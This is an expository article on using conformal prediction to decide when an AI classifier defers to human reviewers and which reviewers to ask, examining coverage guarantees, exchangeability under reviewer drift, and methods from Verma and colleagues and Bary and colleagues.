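# Conformal prediction sets for choosing human reviewers, and whether their guarantees survive reviewer drift

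## Deferring to human reviewers and the split conformal method

Many AI systems that sort images, documents or messages pass some cases to people, and must choose among them when several are available. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, can attach a stated error rate to such choices. The error rate holds if past and future cases are alike in a precise sense, which may not be true when reviewers tire, learn or come to rely on the AI.

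Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, built such a system for skin lesions. A neural network takes a magnified photograph of a lesion and assigns it one of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and the ordinary mole. The system can also defer to up to ten reviewers (researchers usually write "experts"). These had to be simulated, because the image collection includes correct diagnoses but not those made by individual doctors. One reviewer guesses at random. A melanoma specialist is right on 75% of melanomas and 15% of everything else, and a mole specialist is right on 50% of moles and 15% of everything else. Another reviewer is right on 75% of benign lesions and 25% of malignant ones. One of the most accurate, an experienced dermatologist, is right 80% of the time on all seven diagnoses. The higher figures are based on published accuracy rates for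 diagnosing melanoma, which are about 60% with the naked eye and 75% to 84% with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for skin.

A new photograph arrives. Should the network answer it, and if not, whom should the system ask?

### The optimal deferral rule

Deferral means passing a case from the AI model to one or more reviewers. The rejector is the part of the system that decides whether to defer and to whom. In the skin-lesion system, it returns 0 if the network handles the case and a number from 1 to 10 if a reviewer does.

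Suppose that every mistake costs the same and that asking a reviewer costs nothing. For a case x, the system then has these chances of being wrong:

- if the model keeps the case: 1 − (the probability of the likeliest answer, given x)
- if reviewer j gets the case: 1 − (the probability that reviewer j is right, given x)

The overall error rate is the average of these chances over all cases, and a decision about one case does not constrain the decision about another. So the best policy is to choose the option with the smallest chance of error in each case. The optimal rule, as Verma and colleagues state it, is to defer when some reviewer's chance of being right is at least the model's, and to choose the reviewer with the highest chance.

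The rule can keep a case with the network even when a specialist in the most likely diagnosis is free. Suppose a lesion has a 60% chance of being melanoma and a 40% chance of being an ordinary mole, given its photograph. The melanoma specialist is right with probability 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 15%, or 51%. The same calculation gives 45% for the reviewer who is good at benign lesions and 29% for the mole specialist. The network, answering "melanoma", is right 60% of the time, so it should keep the case if only these three reviewers are on duty. The system should defer once the experienced dermatologist, who has an 80% chance of being right, comes on duty.

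When some mistakes are worse than others, as a missed melanoma is worse than a needless biopsy, the same rule applies with expected losses in place of chances. The system defers when the lowest expected loss among the reviewers is no higher than the model's. A reviewer can outperform even the best possible model because the reviewer may know things about the case that are missing from the model's input.

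These probabilities are unknown, so the rejector has to estimate them from training cases for which the correct answer and every reviewer's answer are recorded. Verma and colleagues compared two ways of training it. The first uses a softmax, which turns the network's outputs into shares that add up to one. To recover a reviewer's chance of being right, the system divides that reviewer's share by one minus the sum of all the reviewers' shares. With three reviewers at 0.3 each, the estimate for each is 0.3/0.1, or 300%. An error in one reviewer's share also distorts the estimates for the others. The second, one-vs-all training, gives each reviewer a separate output that always lies between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average gap between estimated and actual reviewer accuracy was about 2 percentage points with one-vs-all training and about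 4.5 with the softmax. On skin lesions, the softmax system at times did worse than the classifier alone as the pool of reviewers grew, while the one-vs-all system never did.

An average error of two points is good, but it comes from simulated reviewers whose habits never changed, and it doesn't bound the error for any one reviewer. Conformal prediction is attractive here because its guarantee doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate.

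### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single choice with a set of choices just large enough to contain the right one at a rate the user picks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the idea to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues, and the split version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-authors. Practitioners mostly use the split version because it fits the model once, while the original refits it for every candidate answer to every new case.

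The set can contain either possible answers to the case, which makes it a label set, or reviewers. Label sets are easier to start with, and for the skin-lesion network the method works as follows.

1. Train the network on one part of the data and hold back n further cases with known diagnoses. These are the calibration cases, and the network must not have trained on them.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an answer fits badly with the model's output. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, begin with one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. Compute the score of the correct diagnosis on every calibration case.
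3. Pick a tolerated error rate α, say 10%. Sort the n scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new photograph, compute the score of each of the seven diagnoses and keep every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold were 0.80, the set would contain every diagnosis the network gives a probability of at least 20%. When the network splits its probability 60 to 40 between melanoma and mole, the set contains both. When it gives mole a probability of 92% for a photograph, the set contains only mole.

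The n + 1 in step 3 is the finite-sample correction. With ten calibration cases and a 10% error rate, it makes the threshold the tenth smallest score, which covers a new case 10 times in 11, or 91%, by the argument in the next part. Without the correction, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, since nine tenths of the scores are at or below it, and coverage would be only 9 in 11, or 82%. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, so there is no kth smallest score and the threshold is infinite. The set then contains all seven diagnoses, which is valid but uninformative.

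The sets are valid whatever score is used, but a bad score makes them large. If the scores were pure noise, each diagnosis would be in the set with probability about 90%, and the average set would hold 6.3 of the seven diagnoses. Because the usefulness of the sets depends almost entirely on the score, Angelopoulos and Bates treat its design as the main engineering decision.

### Why the coverage holds

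The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score on the new case is at or below the threshold, which is the kth smallest of the n calibration scores. The probability that the set misses the correct answer is therefore the probability that the new score exceeds this threshold.

Adding the new score to the n calibration scores gives a combined list of n + 1 scores. We assume for now that no two are equal. The new score is below the kth smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest in the combined list, because both conditions mean that at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it. This equivalence holds for any distinct numbers.

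The next step is the one that uses exchangeability. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 in the combined list. Its chance of being among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than one,

1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The middle term is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. The lower bound still holds when scores tie, but ties can push coverage above the upper bound, by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

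The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy or how the data are distributed. It does require a score function that nobody adjusted after looking at the calibration cases. More precisely, Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable given the training data. The training data can be old or come from another hospital. An outdated model produces larger sets, but their coverage still holds as long as the calibration cases match the cases now coming in.

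Cases are exchangeable when reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Informally, someone given the cases without their dates could do no better than chance at putting them back in order.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, because such draws are always exchangeable but exchangeable cases can depend on one another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, which can stand for whether a reviewer is right or wrong on two successive cases. The reviewer is right on both with probability 1/8, wrong on both with probability 1/8, right only on the first with probability 3/8, and right only on the second with probability 3/8. Swapping the two cases doesn't change these probabilities, so the outcomes are exchangeable. But they are dependent, since the chance of a correct second answer is 1/4 after a correct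 first one, compared with 1/2 when the first result is unknown. Cases drawn at random from a fixed batch without replacement are also exchangeable but dependent. Each hard case drawn makes the next one slightly less likely to be hard, yet every order of the cases is equally likely.

Independence alone does not guarantee exchangeability. Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of morning cases and 70% of afternoon cases, and no case influences the next. The outcomes are independent but not exchangeable, because errors cluster late in the list and a shuffle would spread them out. Fatigue can break exchangeability in this way, but a reviewer who is equally tired throughout calibration and deployment does not break it, however inaccurate their answers are.

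### Ninety-nine calibration cases

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and nine calibration cases have scores above it. The general bounds put coverage between 90% and 91%. Because (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number here, k needs no rounding, and coverage is exactly 90% if there are no ties. With 100 calibration cases, coverage would be 91/101, or about 90.1%.

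That figure is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. It is the coverage a hospital would get if it collected 99 fresh calibration cases before every new patient. In practice, a hospital calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months, so its own long-run coverage is the share of all future scores that fall at or below that threshold.

How far the hospital's coverage strays from 90% depends only on ranks, so we can calculate it without knowing how the scores are distributed. We can replace each score with the proportion of all possible scores at or below it. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and ties have probability zero, the 99 replaced scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The hospital's coverage is the 90th smallest of them, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of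 3.0 percentage points.

So a hospital that calibrates once has about a 46% chance of ending up with true coverage below 90%, and about a 6% chance of ending up below 85%, with everything working as designed. Two remedies are available:

- *More calibration cases.* The spread shrinks with the square root of their number. With 1,000 cases coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly that many for most purposes.
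- *A stricter threshold.* With the same 99 cases, taking the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th cuts the chance of true coverage below 90% from 46% to 6%, at the price of larger sets.

The 90% average requires only that the cases be exchangeable, but the Beta distribution, and therefore the 3-point spread, requires independent draws from one distribution. The spread relies on the distribution of calibration scores approaching the true one as the number of scores grows, which exchangeability alone does not guarantee.

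Checking the coverage of a running system adds another source of noise. If the hospital counts how often the set contained the correct diagnosis over the next 100 patients, the count varies both because the threshold came from only 99 cases and because 100 patients is a small sample. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for the combined standard deviation, which is 4.2 percentage points here. An observed coverage of 85% is then only a little more than one standard deviation below target, which is weak evidence that the reviewers or anything else has changed.

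### What an average leaves open

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is the probability, averaged over all cases, that the set contains what it should. Conditional coverage is the same probability for cases of a given kind. Angelopoulos and Bates show the difference with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the correct answer for the large group and never for the small one, marginal coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

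In the worst case, all the errors fall on one group, and a group that makes up a share w of the cases then has an error rate of α/w. At α = 10%, half of the cases could have an error rate of 20%, or a fifth of them could have a rate of 50%. For any group with a tenth of the cases or less, the worst case is 100%, so marginal coverage gives it no protection. Examples of such groups are one hour of a ten-hour shift and the cases that go to one reviewer when ten share the work equally. Errors may well cluster by reviewer, because the rejector sends each reviewer a particular kind of case and not a random sample.

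Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever recurs, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual photograph, whatever the distribution of the data, and still produce useful sets. Suppose x is any photograph and y is any diagnosis, right or wrong. We can alter the real population so that, with a tiny probability ε, a case is exactly x with correct diagnosis y. In the altered population x always has the diagnosis y, because x has no chance of turning up otherwise. The method must therefore include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. But n calibration cases from the altered population look just like n real ones, except with probability at most nε. So on real data, too, the method must include y at least 90% of the time, less nε, and ε can be as small as we like. Since y was arbitrary, every diagnosis has to appear in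 the set for x at least 90% of the time. A method that ignored the photograph and listed all seven diagnoses for a random 90% of patients, and none for the rest, would do as well.

The guarantee can hold within each group if someone defines the groups before calibration. The system computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases and applies to each new case the threshold for its group. The rank argument then works within every group. Groups can be defined by type of patient, hour of the day, or the reviewer whom an already trained rejector would pick. They can also be defined by the correct diagnosis, so that the 90% guarantee holds for melanomas specifically. Because the correct diagnosis of a new case is unknown, the system then tests each candidate diagnosis against the threshold for that diagnosis.

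Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more data. Splitting 99 calibration cases among ten groups leaves about ten in each. The threshold in a group of ten is its largest score, and the standard deviation of the group's coverage is about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for a single threshold based on all 99 cases. A cruder option is to keep the single threshold but set a much lower error rate. An overall error rate of 1% guarantees a rate of at most 10% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is then the largest score of all, which makes the sets larger.

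A hospital that wanted the guarantee for each of ten reviewers in each of eight hours would have 80 groups. It would need 720 calibration cases, divided evenly among the groups, for every threshold to be finite, and 7,920 to bring the spread in each group down to 3 points. Those thresholds would account for afternoons that are always worse than mornings, but would not help on an afternoon worse than any in the calibration data.

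## Conformal sets of reviewers and what they guarantee

Verma and colleagues proposed conformal sets whose members are human reviewers, for settings where a second or third opinion is easy to get, for example because the system can message several doctors at once. When the rejector defers a case, the system asks everyone in the set and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Ideally the set has one member when one reviewer is clearly the right person to ask, and more when several are good or the system cannot tell them apart.

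Building the set requires a score for each reviewer and a threshold computed from the calibration cases. The threshold has two versions, each with a different guarantee.

### How the network scores reviewers

The score s_j is the network's estimate of the chance that reviewer j is right on the case. For skin lesions, the network has seven outputs for the diagnoses and up to ten for the reviewers, and training adjusts them all to minimize a loss. On a training case with correct diagnosis y, the softmax loss is

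−log(share of y) − the sum of log(share of reviewer j) over all reviewers who were right.

The loss falls when the correct diagnosis and the reviewers who found it get larger shares. Because the shares add up to one, they compete. Over many cases like x, the diagnoses pull with a total weight of 1, and reviewer j pulls with weight p_j, the true chance that this reviewer is right. The loss is lowest when reviewer j's share is

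t_j = p_j / (1 + p_1 + … + p_J),

where J is the number of reviewers. Suppose three reviewers have chances of 80%, 50% and 20%. Their shares are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08, which leaves 0.40 for the diagnoses. This is why dividing a share by what is left for the diagnoses recovers the chance: 0.32/0.40 = 80%.

In one-vs-all training, the raw output g_j for each reviewer j is converted to the score s_j = 1/(1 + exp(−g_j)). The penalty is −log(s_j) if the reviewer was right and −log(1 − s_j) if the reviewer was wrong.

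Verma and colleagues prove that both losses are consistent, meaning that minimizing them leads to the optimal deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough network. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, credit them as the first to extend the earlier single-reviewer losses to several reviewers. The two losses behave differently when data is limited. In one simulation with four reviewers, one always guessed while the other three improved from 20% to 95% accuracy on half the classes. The softmax system's error in estimating the guesser's accuracy rose almost in step with the others' skill, while the one-vs-all system estimated it well throughout.

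Both losses perform worse as the pool grows. With twenty reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, the reviewers take 14/15 of the softmax shares, leaving 1/15 for all the diagnoses together, so the correct diagnosis barely stands out from the others. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a large photo collection, by adding simulated reviewers who specialize in dog breeds. As the pool grew from four reviewers to twenty, the one-vs-all system's error rose from 45.8% to 66.6%, and the softmax system's from 42.7% to 48.0%. An optimal system would never get worse with more reviewers. Their remedy counts only the highest-ranked of the reviewers who were right on each training case, and it kept the error near 42%. With eight real annotators on the MiceBone image collection, it cut the one-vs-all error from 16.7% to 13.0%. But the accompanying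 proof shows only that the method recovers the best reviewer's chance of being right, and a reviewer set needs a usable score for every reviewer.

As with label sets, bad scores make the sets larger but leave the guarantee intact.

### The naive statistic

The version that Verma and colleagues call naive adapts a method for label sets. On each calibration case, the system adds up the reviewers' scores from highest to lowest until the total includes every reviewer who was right.

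Suppose five reviewers have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and only those with 0.9 and 0.4 were right on this case. The statistic is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0. It includes the 0.7 reviewer, who was wrong, because that reviewer ranks above one who was right. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these totals. If the threshold were 2.25, a new case with the same five scores would get a set of four reviewers, since the first four scores add up to 2.2 and all five add up to 2.3.

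The set includes every correct reviewer exactly when the new case's statistic is at or below the threshold. By the same rank argument, this happens with probability at least 90%. If no reviewer is correct, the statistic is zero and the case counts as covered.

These sets tend to be much too large. One reason is that reviewers' scores, unlike the probabilities of diagnoses, do not add up to one. Their total estimates how many reviewers will be right, which might be eight on an easy case and two on a hard one. A threshold of 4, computed from a mixture of the two, puts every reviewer in the set on hard cases, where the choice of reviewer matters most.

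The other reason is luck. Suppose ten reviewers sort photographs into ten classes. On a given photograph, one specialist is certain to be right and the other nine guess, each with a 10% chance of being right. Ideally the set would hold only the specialist, but leaving out one guesser means missing a correct reviewer 10% of the time, and leaving out two means missing at least one 19% of the time. If every photograph is like this and every set must be the same size, the set has to include nine of the ten reviewers. Perfect scores would not help, because the statistic counts a lucky guess the same as an answer the reviewer knew.

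### The miss rate and conformal risk control

To get smaller sets, Verma and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing requirement with a limit on the miss rate, which is the expected loss. The loss on each case is the share of correct reviewers whom the set leaves out. If four reviewers were right and the set contains three of them, the loss is 1/4. When no reviewer is right, the loss is defined as zero, so the case counts as a success.

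Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction to losses of this kind. It needs a setting λ for which a larger value gives a larger set, and a loss that never rises as the set grows. If the loss is at most B, the rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss on the n calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For the miss rate, B is 1 because the set can at worst leave out all the correct reviewers. With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the condition becomes 0.99 × (average loss) + 0.01 ≤ 0.10, so the 99 losses may add up to at most 9, an average of about 9.1%. Nine cases could miss every correct reviewer, or eighteen could miss half of them. If the loss is 1 whenever the set misses any correct reviewer and 0 otherwise, at most nine cases may fail, which is the same as the split conformal rule.

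*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) sets out a proof that compares this λ with one that nobody can compute. Suppose we also knew the losses on the new case, and picked the smallest λ that kept the average loss over all 100 cases at or below 10%. The 100 cases are exchangeable, so the new case's expected loss at that λ equals the expected average, which is at most 10%. The real rule uses only the other 99 cases and sets the missing loss to 1, the worst possible value, so its λ is never smaller than the hypothetical one. A larger λ gives a larger set, which cannot leave out more correct reviewers, so the loss on the new case is no higher than under the hypothetical rule.

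The set to which Verma and colleagues apply the rule has two further parameters, κ and β. They call it the regularized set, and reviewer j belongs to it when

s_j + β(s_j − κ) > 1 − λ.

The adjustment is meant to lower scores below κ and raise scores above it. To choose κ, they pool the scores of all correct reviewers over the tuning cases and take the level that about 90% of those scores reach. They choose β from a grid of values up to 3.5 to make the sets small, and λ from 1,500 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. They use 30% of the deferred cases for tuning and the other 70% for calibration, so that the tuning doesn't interfere with the guarantee, which applies only to deferred cases.

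Rearranging the condition gives

s_j > (1 − λ + βκ)/(1 + β),

which is one cut-off on the estimated chance of being right, the same for every reviewer. So κ and β don't change which sets are possible. If λ could take any value, risk control would end up at the same cut-off whatever κ and β were. They have an effect only through the limits and spacing of the grid. With κ = 0.3 and β = 2, for example, the cut-off runs from about 0.53 at λ = 0 down to 0.2 at λ = 1, and a reviewer with a score of 0.15 can never join. If the average loss is still above 9/99 at λ = 1, no value on the grid satisfies the rule. The guarantee then lapses unless the system falls back on asking everyone, which brings the miss rate to zero. For the same reason, the sets are not always as small as Verma and colleagues state. They say that a regularized set never contains anyone with a score below κ, but this holds only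 while λ is at most 1 − κ.

Most of the gain over the naive statistic must therefore come from the rest of the design. The loss measures the share of correct reviewers missed, and the design includes or excludes each reviewer based on their own score rather than a running total.

Even so, luck is still a problem when using the miss rate. In the example of one specialist and nine guessers, a set holding only the specialist misses on average 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the correct reviewers. Each guesser accounts for a ninth of that, or 3.9 percentage points. Leaving out two guessers keeps the miss rate at 7.7% and leaving out three raises it to 11.6%, so a system that always asks the same number of people must still ask eight.

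### Four different events

It is easy to read a guarantee about reviewer sets as a promise about something else. Four events matter here:

| Event | What the method offers |
|---|---|
| The best reviewer is in the set | The paper announces a 1 − α guarantee, but neither statistic provides it |
| Every correct reviewer is in the set | The naive statistic makes this at least 1 − α probable |
| Few correct reviewers are missed on average | The regularized set keeps the miss rate at or below α |
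| The final decision is right | No guarantee, only measured accuracy |

Verma and colleagues define the best reviewer as the one with the highest chance of being right, given the case, and say they want a set that leaves this person out with probability at most α. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *Learning to Defer to One, Multiple, or a Population of Expert(s)*, state the same goal. Calibration cases cannot show directly whether a set achieved it, because they record who was right, and on any one case the best reviewer may be wrong while a guesser is right. If the scores always ranked the reviewers correctly, every nonempty set would include the best one, and the system would not need calibration to find that person. When Verma and colleagues describe their experiments, they instead promise that the sets cover all the reliable reviewers.

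The naive statistic still implies a weaker guarantee for the best reviewer. Suppose the best reviewer has an 80% chance of being right on each case. If the set leaves them out when they are right, it has missed a correct reviewer, which happens in at most 10% of all cases. The set can also leave them out whenever they are wrong, which happens in 20% of cases. So the set includes the best reviewer at least 70% of the time, compared with the announced 90%.

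A limit on the miss rate guarantees even less. If ten reviewers are right on every case and the set always leaves out the same one, the miss rate is exactly 10%. The regularized set's guarantee holds, but the probability of including every correct reviewer is zero, and the omitted reviewer could be the best of the ten. Conversely, a set that misses someone on at most 10% of cases misses at most 10% of the correct reviewers on average.

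Both guarantees also apply only after the rejector has decided to defer, so they don't cover cases the model should have deferred but handled itself. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to the decision to defer, so that the rejector can return both "defer" and "do not defer" when it is uncertain.

### Why the majority can still be wrong

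Suppose the reviewer set for a melanoma has five members. Two recognize it, and the other three call it an ordinary mole. No one outside the set recognizes it. The loss is zero because the set contains every correct reviewer, but its members vote three to two for the mole, and the patient goes home without treatment.

Neither guarantee limits how many wrong reviewers the set contains. Adding a reviewer never makes either guarantee harder to meet, because it can't increase the number of correct reviewers left out. It can, however, change the result of a majority vote. If two of five reviewers are right and the system asks only one of those two, it gets the correct answer. Adding two of the wrong reviewers overturns that answer, and then adding the other correct reviewer produces a tie. The error of a majority vote can therefore rise or fall as the set grows, so ordinary conformal risk control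 does not apply to it.

Angelopoulos gives a guarantee for losses that can both rise and fall as the setting increases, but it allows the expected loss to exceed the target. If the setting comes from a fixed list of values and the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the maximum excess shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of calibration cases. With eleven settings, such as asking zero to ten reviewers, the bound is about 20 percentage points above the target at 99 calibration cases and about 7 points above it at 1,000. With 99 cases, a target of 10% therefore guarantees an expected error rate of at most about 30%.

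The bound also assumes that at least one setting has zero loss on every case. Asking every reviewer meets this condition for the miss rate, but no setting meets it for errors in the final decision when reviewers are fallible, because they may all be wrong on the same case. A hospital could meet it by making a biopsy the last setting, if the biopsy defines the correct diagnosis. The system would then control the error rate by sending enough difficult cases for biopsy.

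How often a vote goes wrong depends on whether the reviewers make the same errors. Reviewers who guess spread their votes over the wrong answers, so two correct reviewers can often win against several guessers. But doctors who had the same training or used the same textbook may make the same mistake on the same lesion, and then a few correct reviewers lose. The scores estimate only the chance that each reviewer is right, not whether their errors agree.

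### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Verma and colleagues tested the sets on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated reviewers and a 10% level. Each reviewer was always right on some of the ten classes. Without noise, reviewers were always wrong on the other classes. With noise, they guessed on those classes, so an unreliable reviewer was sometimes right by chance. The ideal set would contain only the reliable reviewers, so its size should equal their number.

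Without noise, the naive sets were considerably too large, though less so with one-vs-all scores than with softmax scores. The regularized sets were almost exactly the ideal size with both. When the unreliable reviewers guessed, the naive sets were far too large under both losses, as the example of the specialist and nine guessers suggests. The regularized sets stayed close to the ideal size, and were slightly closer with softmax scores when two to five reviewers were reliable.

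Those small sets are what a user wants, but they can conflict with a 10% target miss rate. If unreliable reviewers are right one time in ten, a set with exactly the reliable ones misses about 23% of the correct reviewers when two of the ten are reliable, and about 8% when five are. Such sets could meet the 10% target overall only if cases with many reliable reviewers offset cases with few, which a marginal guarantee permits. The experimental results include set sizes and accuracy but not the miss rate, so they do not show whether the regularized sets met the target.

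The accuracy comparison was between taking a majority vote of the conformal set and always asking the five top-ranked reviewers. When only one or two reviewers were reliable, the system was about 90% accurate with conformal sets and less than 80% accurate with the fixed group. With three or more reliable reviewers, the two methods were equally accurate, because three correct votes are a majority of five.

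The fixed group of five is a weak baseline in the cases where it lost, because it must include three or four unreliable people. The ordinary deferral rule, which asks only the top-ranked reviewer, would be a stronger baseline, but the experiment does not include it. The comparison should also include *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025), which trains a system to decide how many reviewers to ask for each case. That method has a proof of consistency but no stated error rate for the resulting group.

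A further experiment shows that smaller sets can reduce accuracy. Each of the ten reviewers was always right on one class of their own, and Verma and colleagues varied the chance of being right on the other nine classes (the overlap) from 10% to 95%. The naive sets contained nearly everyone throughout, and their votes were slightly more accurate than those of the fixed five. The regularized sets adapted to the overlap, but their accuracy dropped somewhat when it was low, because smaller sets had fewer people who were right by chance and could back up the specialist. The researchers had hoped for sets of about one under full specialization. But 10% overlap is the case of the specialist and nine guessers, where a set of one misses 35% of the correct reviewers, so a user who wants only the specialist has to give up the 10% limit on the miss rate.

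The reviewers in these experiments were also simulated with fixed habits, so the calibration and test cases were exchangeable by design. The results therefore show how the sets behave when cases are exchangeable, not when reviewers tire or improve. The paper's hate speech and galaxy tasks used human annotations, but for the basic deferral system, not the reviewer sets.

Calibration also requires every reviewer to answer every calibration case, including cases on which the system would never have asked them. This is because the naive statistic depends on the lowest-ranked reviewer who was right, and the miss rate depends on how many were right in all. For ten reviewers and 99 calibration cases, that is 990 answers. If another 30% of the deferred cases go to tuning κ and β, the total is about 1,400, before counting the answers needed to train the network. Standard training needs the same complete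 records, as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out. In daily use, a hospital gets answers only from the reviewers it asks, so it cannot update the threshold from its ordinary records.

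## Conformal sets of labels used to choose a reviewer

Calibrating a reviewer set requires every reviewer to answer every calibration case. An alternative design builds a conformal set of possible labels, which requires only calibration cases with known answers, and uses that set to decide whether a person should see a case and, if so, which person.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, propose a rule of this kind. If the label set contains one label, the system accepts it. If the set contains several, the case goes to the reviewer with the best record of telling those labels apart. If the set is empty, which some scores allow, the case goes to the reviewer with the highest overall accuracy. The rule works with any existing classifier and doesn't require training a rejector.

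### The segregativity rule

The system needs an assessment set for each reviewer, containing past cases with known answers that the reviewer has answered. For a new case, it keeps only the assessment cases where the correct answer and the reviewer's answer are both in the new case's label set. The share of these that the reviewer got right is the reviewer's segregativity, and the system gives the case to the reviewer with the highest value.

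Suppose two reviewers have each assessed 60 lesions, 20 for each of three diagnoses (a keratosis is a harmless scaly growth). Each cell lists how many times the reviewer answered melanoma, mole and keratosis, in that order:

| Correct diagnosis | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 16, 4, 0 | 15, 1, 4 |
| Mole | 4, 16, 0 | 1, 15, 4 |
| Keratosis | 0, 0, 20 | 5, 5, 10 |

A is right on 52 of the 60 lesions (87%) and B on 40 (67%). For a new lesion with the label set {melanoma, mole}, A was right on 32 of 40 qualifying cases, a segregativity of 80%, and B was right on 30 of 32, or 94%. The lesion therefore goes to B, a specialist, whereas a ranking by overall accuracy would have sent it to A.

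But the 94% excludes eight cases, all melanomas or moles, that B called keratoses. Counting those, B was right on 30 of 40, or 75%, which is worse than A. Segregativity therefore estimates how well a reviewer would do if they had to choose a label from the set. A hospital that routes cases this way should show the reviewer the set and require them to choose from it.

The rule also does not use the probabilities the model assigns to the answers in the set. Suppose one reviewer is right on 95% of melanomas and 60% of moles, a second is right on 75% and 80%, and neither ever gives a third answer. With equal numbers of melanomas and moles in the assessment sets, both have a segregativity of 77.5%, so the rule ranks them equally. But if the model gives melanoma a probability of 80%, the first reviewer will be right 88% of the time and the second 76%.

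Ties are common because assessment sets are small. With 40 qualifying cases, a reviewer who is right 97% of the time has about a 30% chance of a perfect score. Bary and colleagues break ties at random to spread the work, or choose the cheapest reviewer. In an earlier version of their experiments with real annotators, the people the system chose each handled up to 11 times fewer cases than under a rule that always chose the most accurate person. Random tie-breaking probably explains much of that difference.

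### Accuracy, workload and reviewer answers

Bary and colleagues compared their rule with learned deferral on two image collections, using three standard networks. CIFAR10-H adds human answers to CIFAR-10 photographs. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, and for these they had to use synthetic reviewers. The CIFAR10-H reviewers can't be individual people either, because learned deferral used 50,000 answers from each reviewer and the real annotators gave 200 each. The figures below are averages over the three networks, and those for learned deferral come from Verma and colleagues' system, starting from a pre-trained classifier.

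| Collection | Method | Accuracy | Cases deferred | Answers needed per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-H | Model alone | 92.1% | 0% | – |
| | Best reviewer alone | 99.0% | 100% | – |
| | Learned deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 |
| | Segregativity | 99.3% | 58% | 1,500 |
| HAM10000 | Model alone | 82.2% | 0% | – |
| | Best reviewer alone | 80.6% | 100% | – |
| | Learned deferral | 89.8% | 11% | 8,000 |
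| | Segregativity | 90.1% | 36% | 840 |

On CIFAR10-H, segregativity gives up 0.3 points of accuracy, leaves 42% of the photographs to the model and uses 3% of the reviewer answers. Learned deferral outperforms Bary and colleagues' method once it has enough data. They estimate that the pre-trained system needs between 11,400 and 17,700 answered cases to do so reliably.

On skin lesions the two methods are about equally accurate, but segregativity defers three times as many cases. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the learned system's extra training of the classifier, which made it 4 to 5 points more accurate on its own. Segregativity needs 7,160 fewer answers per reviewer at the start but, because it defers more, about 25 more per 100 cases once in use. A hospital would therefore have to process about 29,000 cases for each reviewer in the pool before the extra answers cancelled the initial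 saving.

One-label sets are a weak point because nobody reviews them. Coverage is only marginal, so the misses may concentrate where the model is overconfident. If 60% of cases get one-label sets at a 10% error rate, the model could be wrong on as many as 17% of the cases it answers alone. A reader raises this problem in the comments on Jessica's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog. People are likely to assume that a one-label set is right at least 90% of the time, which may not be true. A hospital could find out by separately measuring the model's accuracy on its one-label cases.

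### Choosing several reviewers

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the label set to pick a group of reviewers. Its algorithm needs each reviewer's confusion matrix, a table like the one above that records how often the reviewer gives each answer for each correct label.

1. Every reviewer gives an initial answer, choosing from all the labels. The system drops anyone whose answer is outside the label set.
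2. For each label in the set, the system looks up how likely each remaining reviewer would be to give their answer if that label were correct, counting only answers in the set. It converts this probability q to odds, q/(1 − q).
3. For each label, it multiplies together all the odds above 1. The label with the largest product becomes the provisional answer.
4. It selects the reviewers whose odds for the provisional answer are above 1. They answer again, this time choosing only from the label set, and the majority decides.

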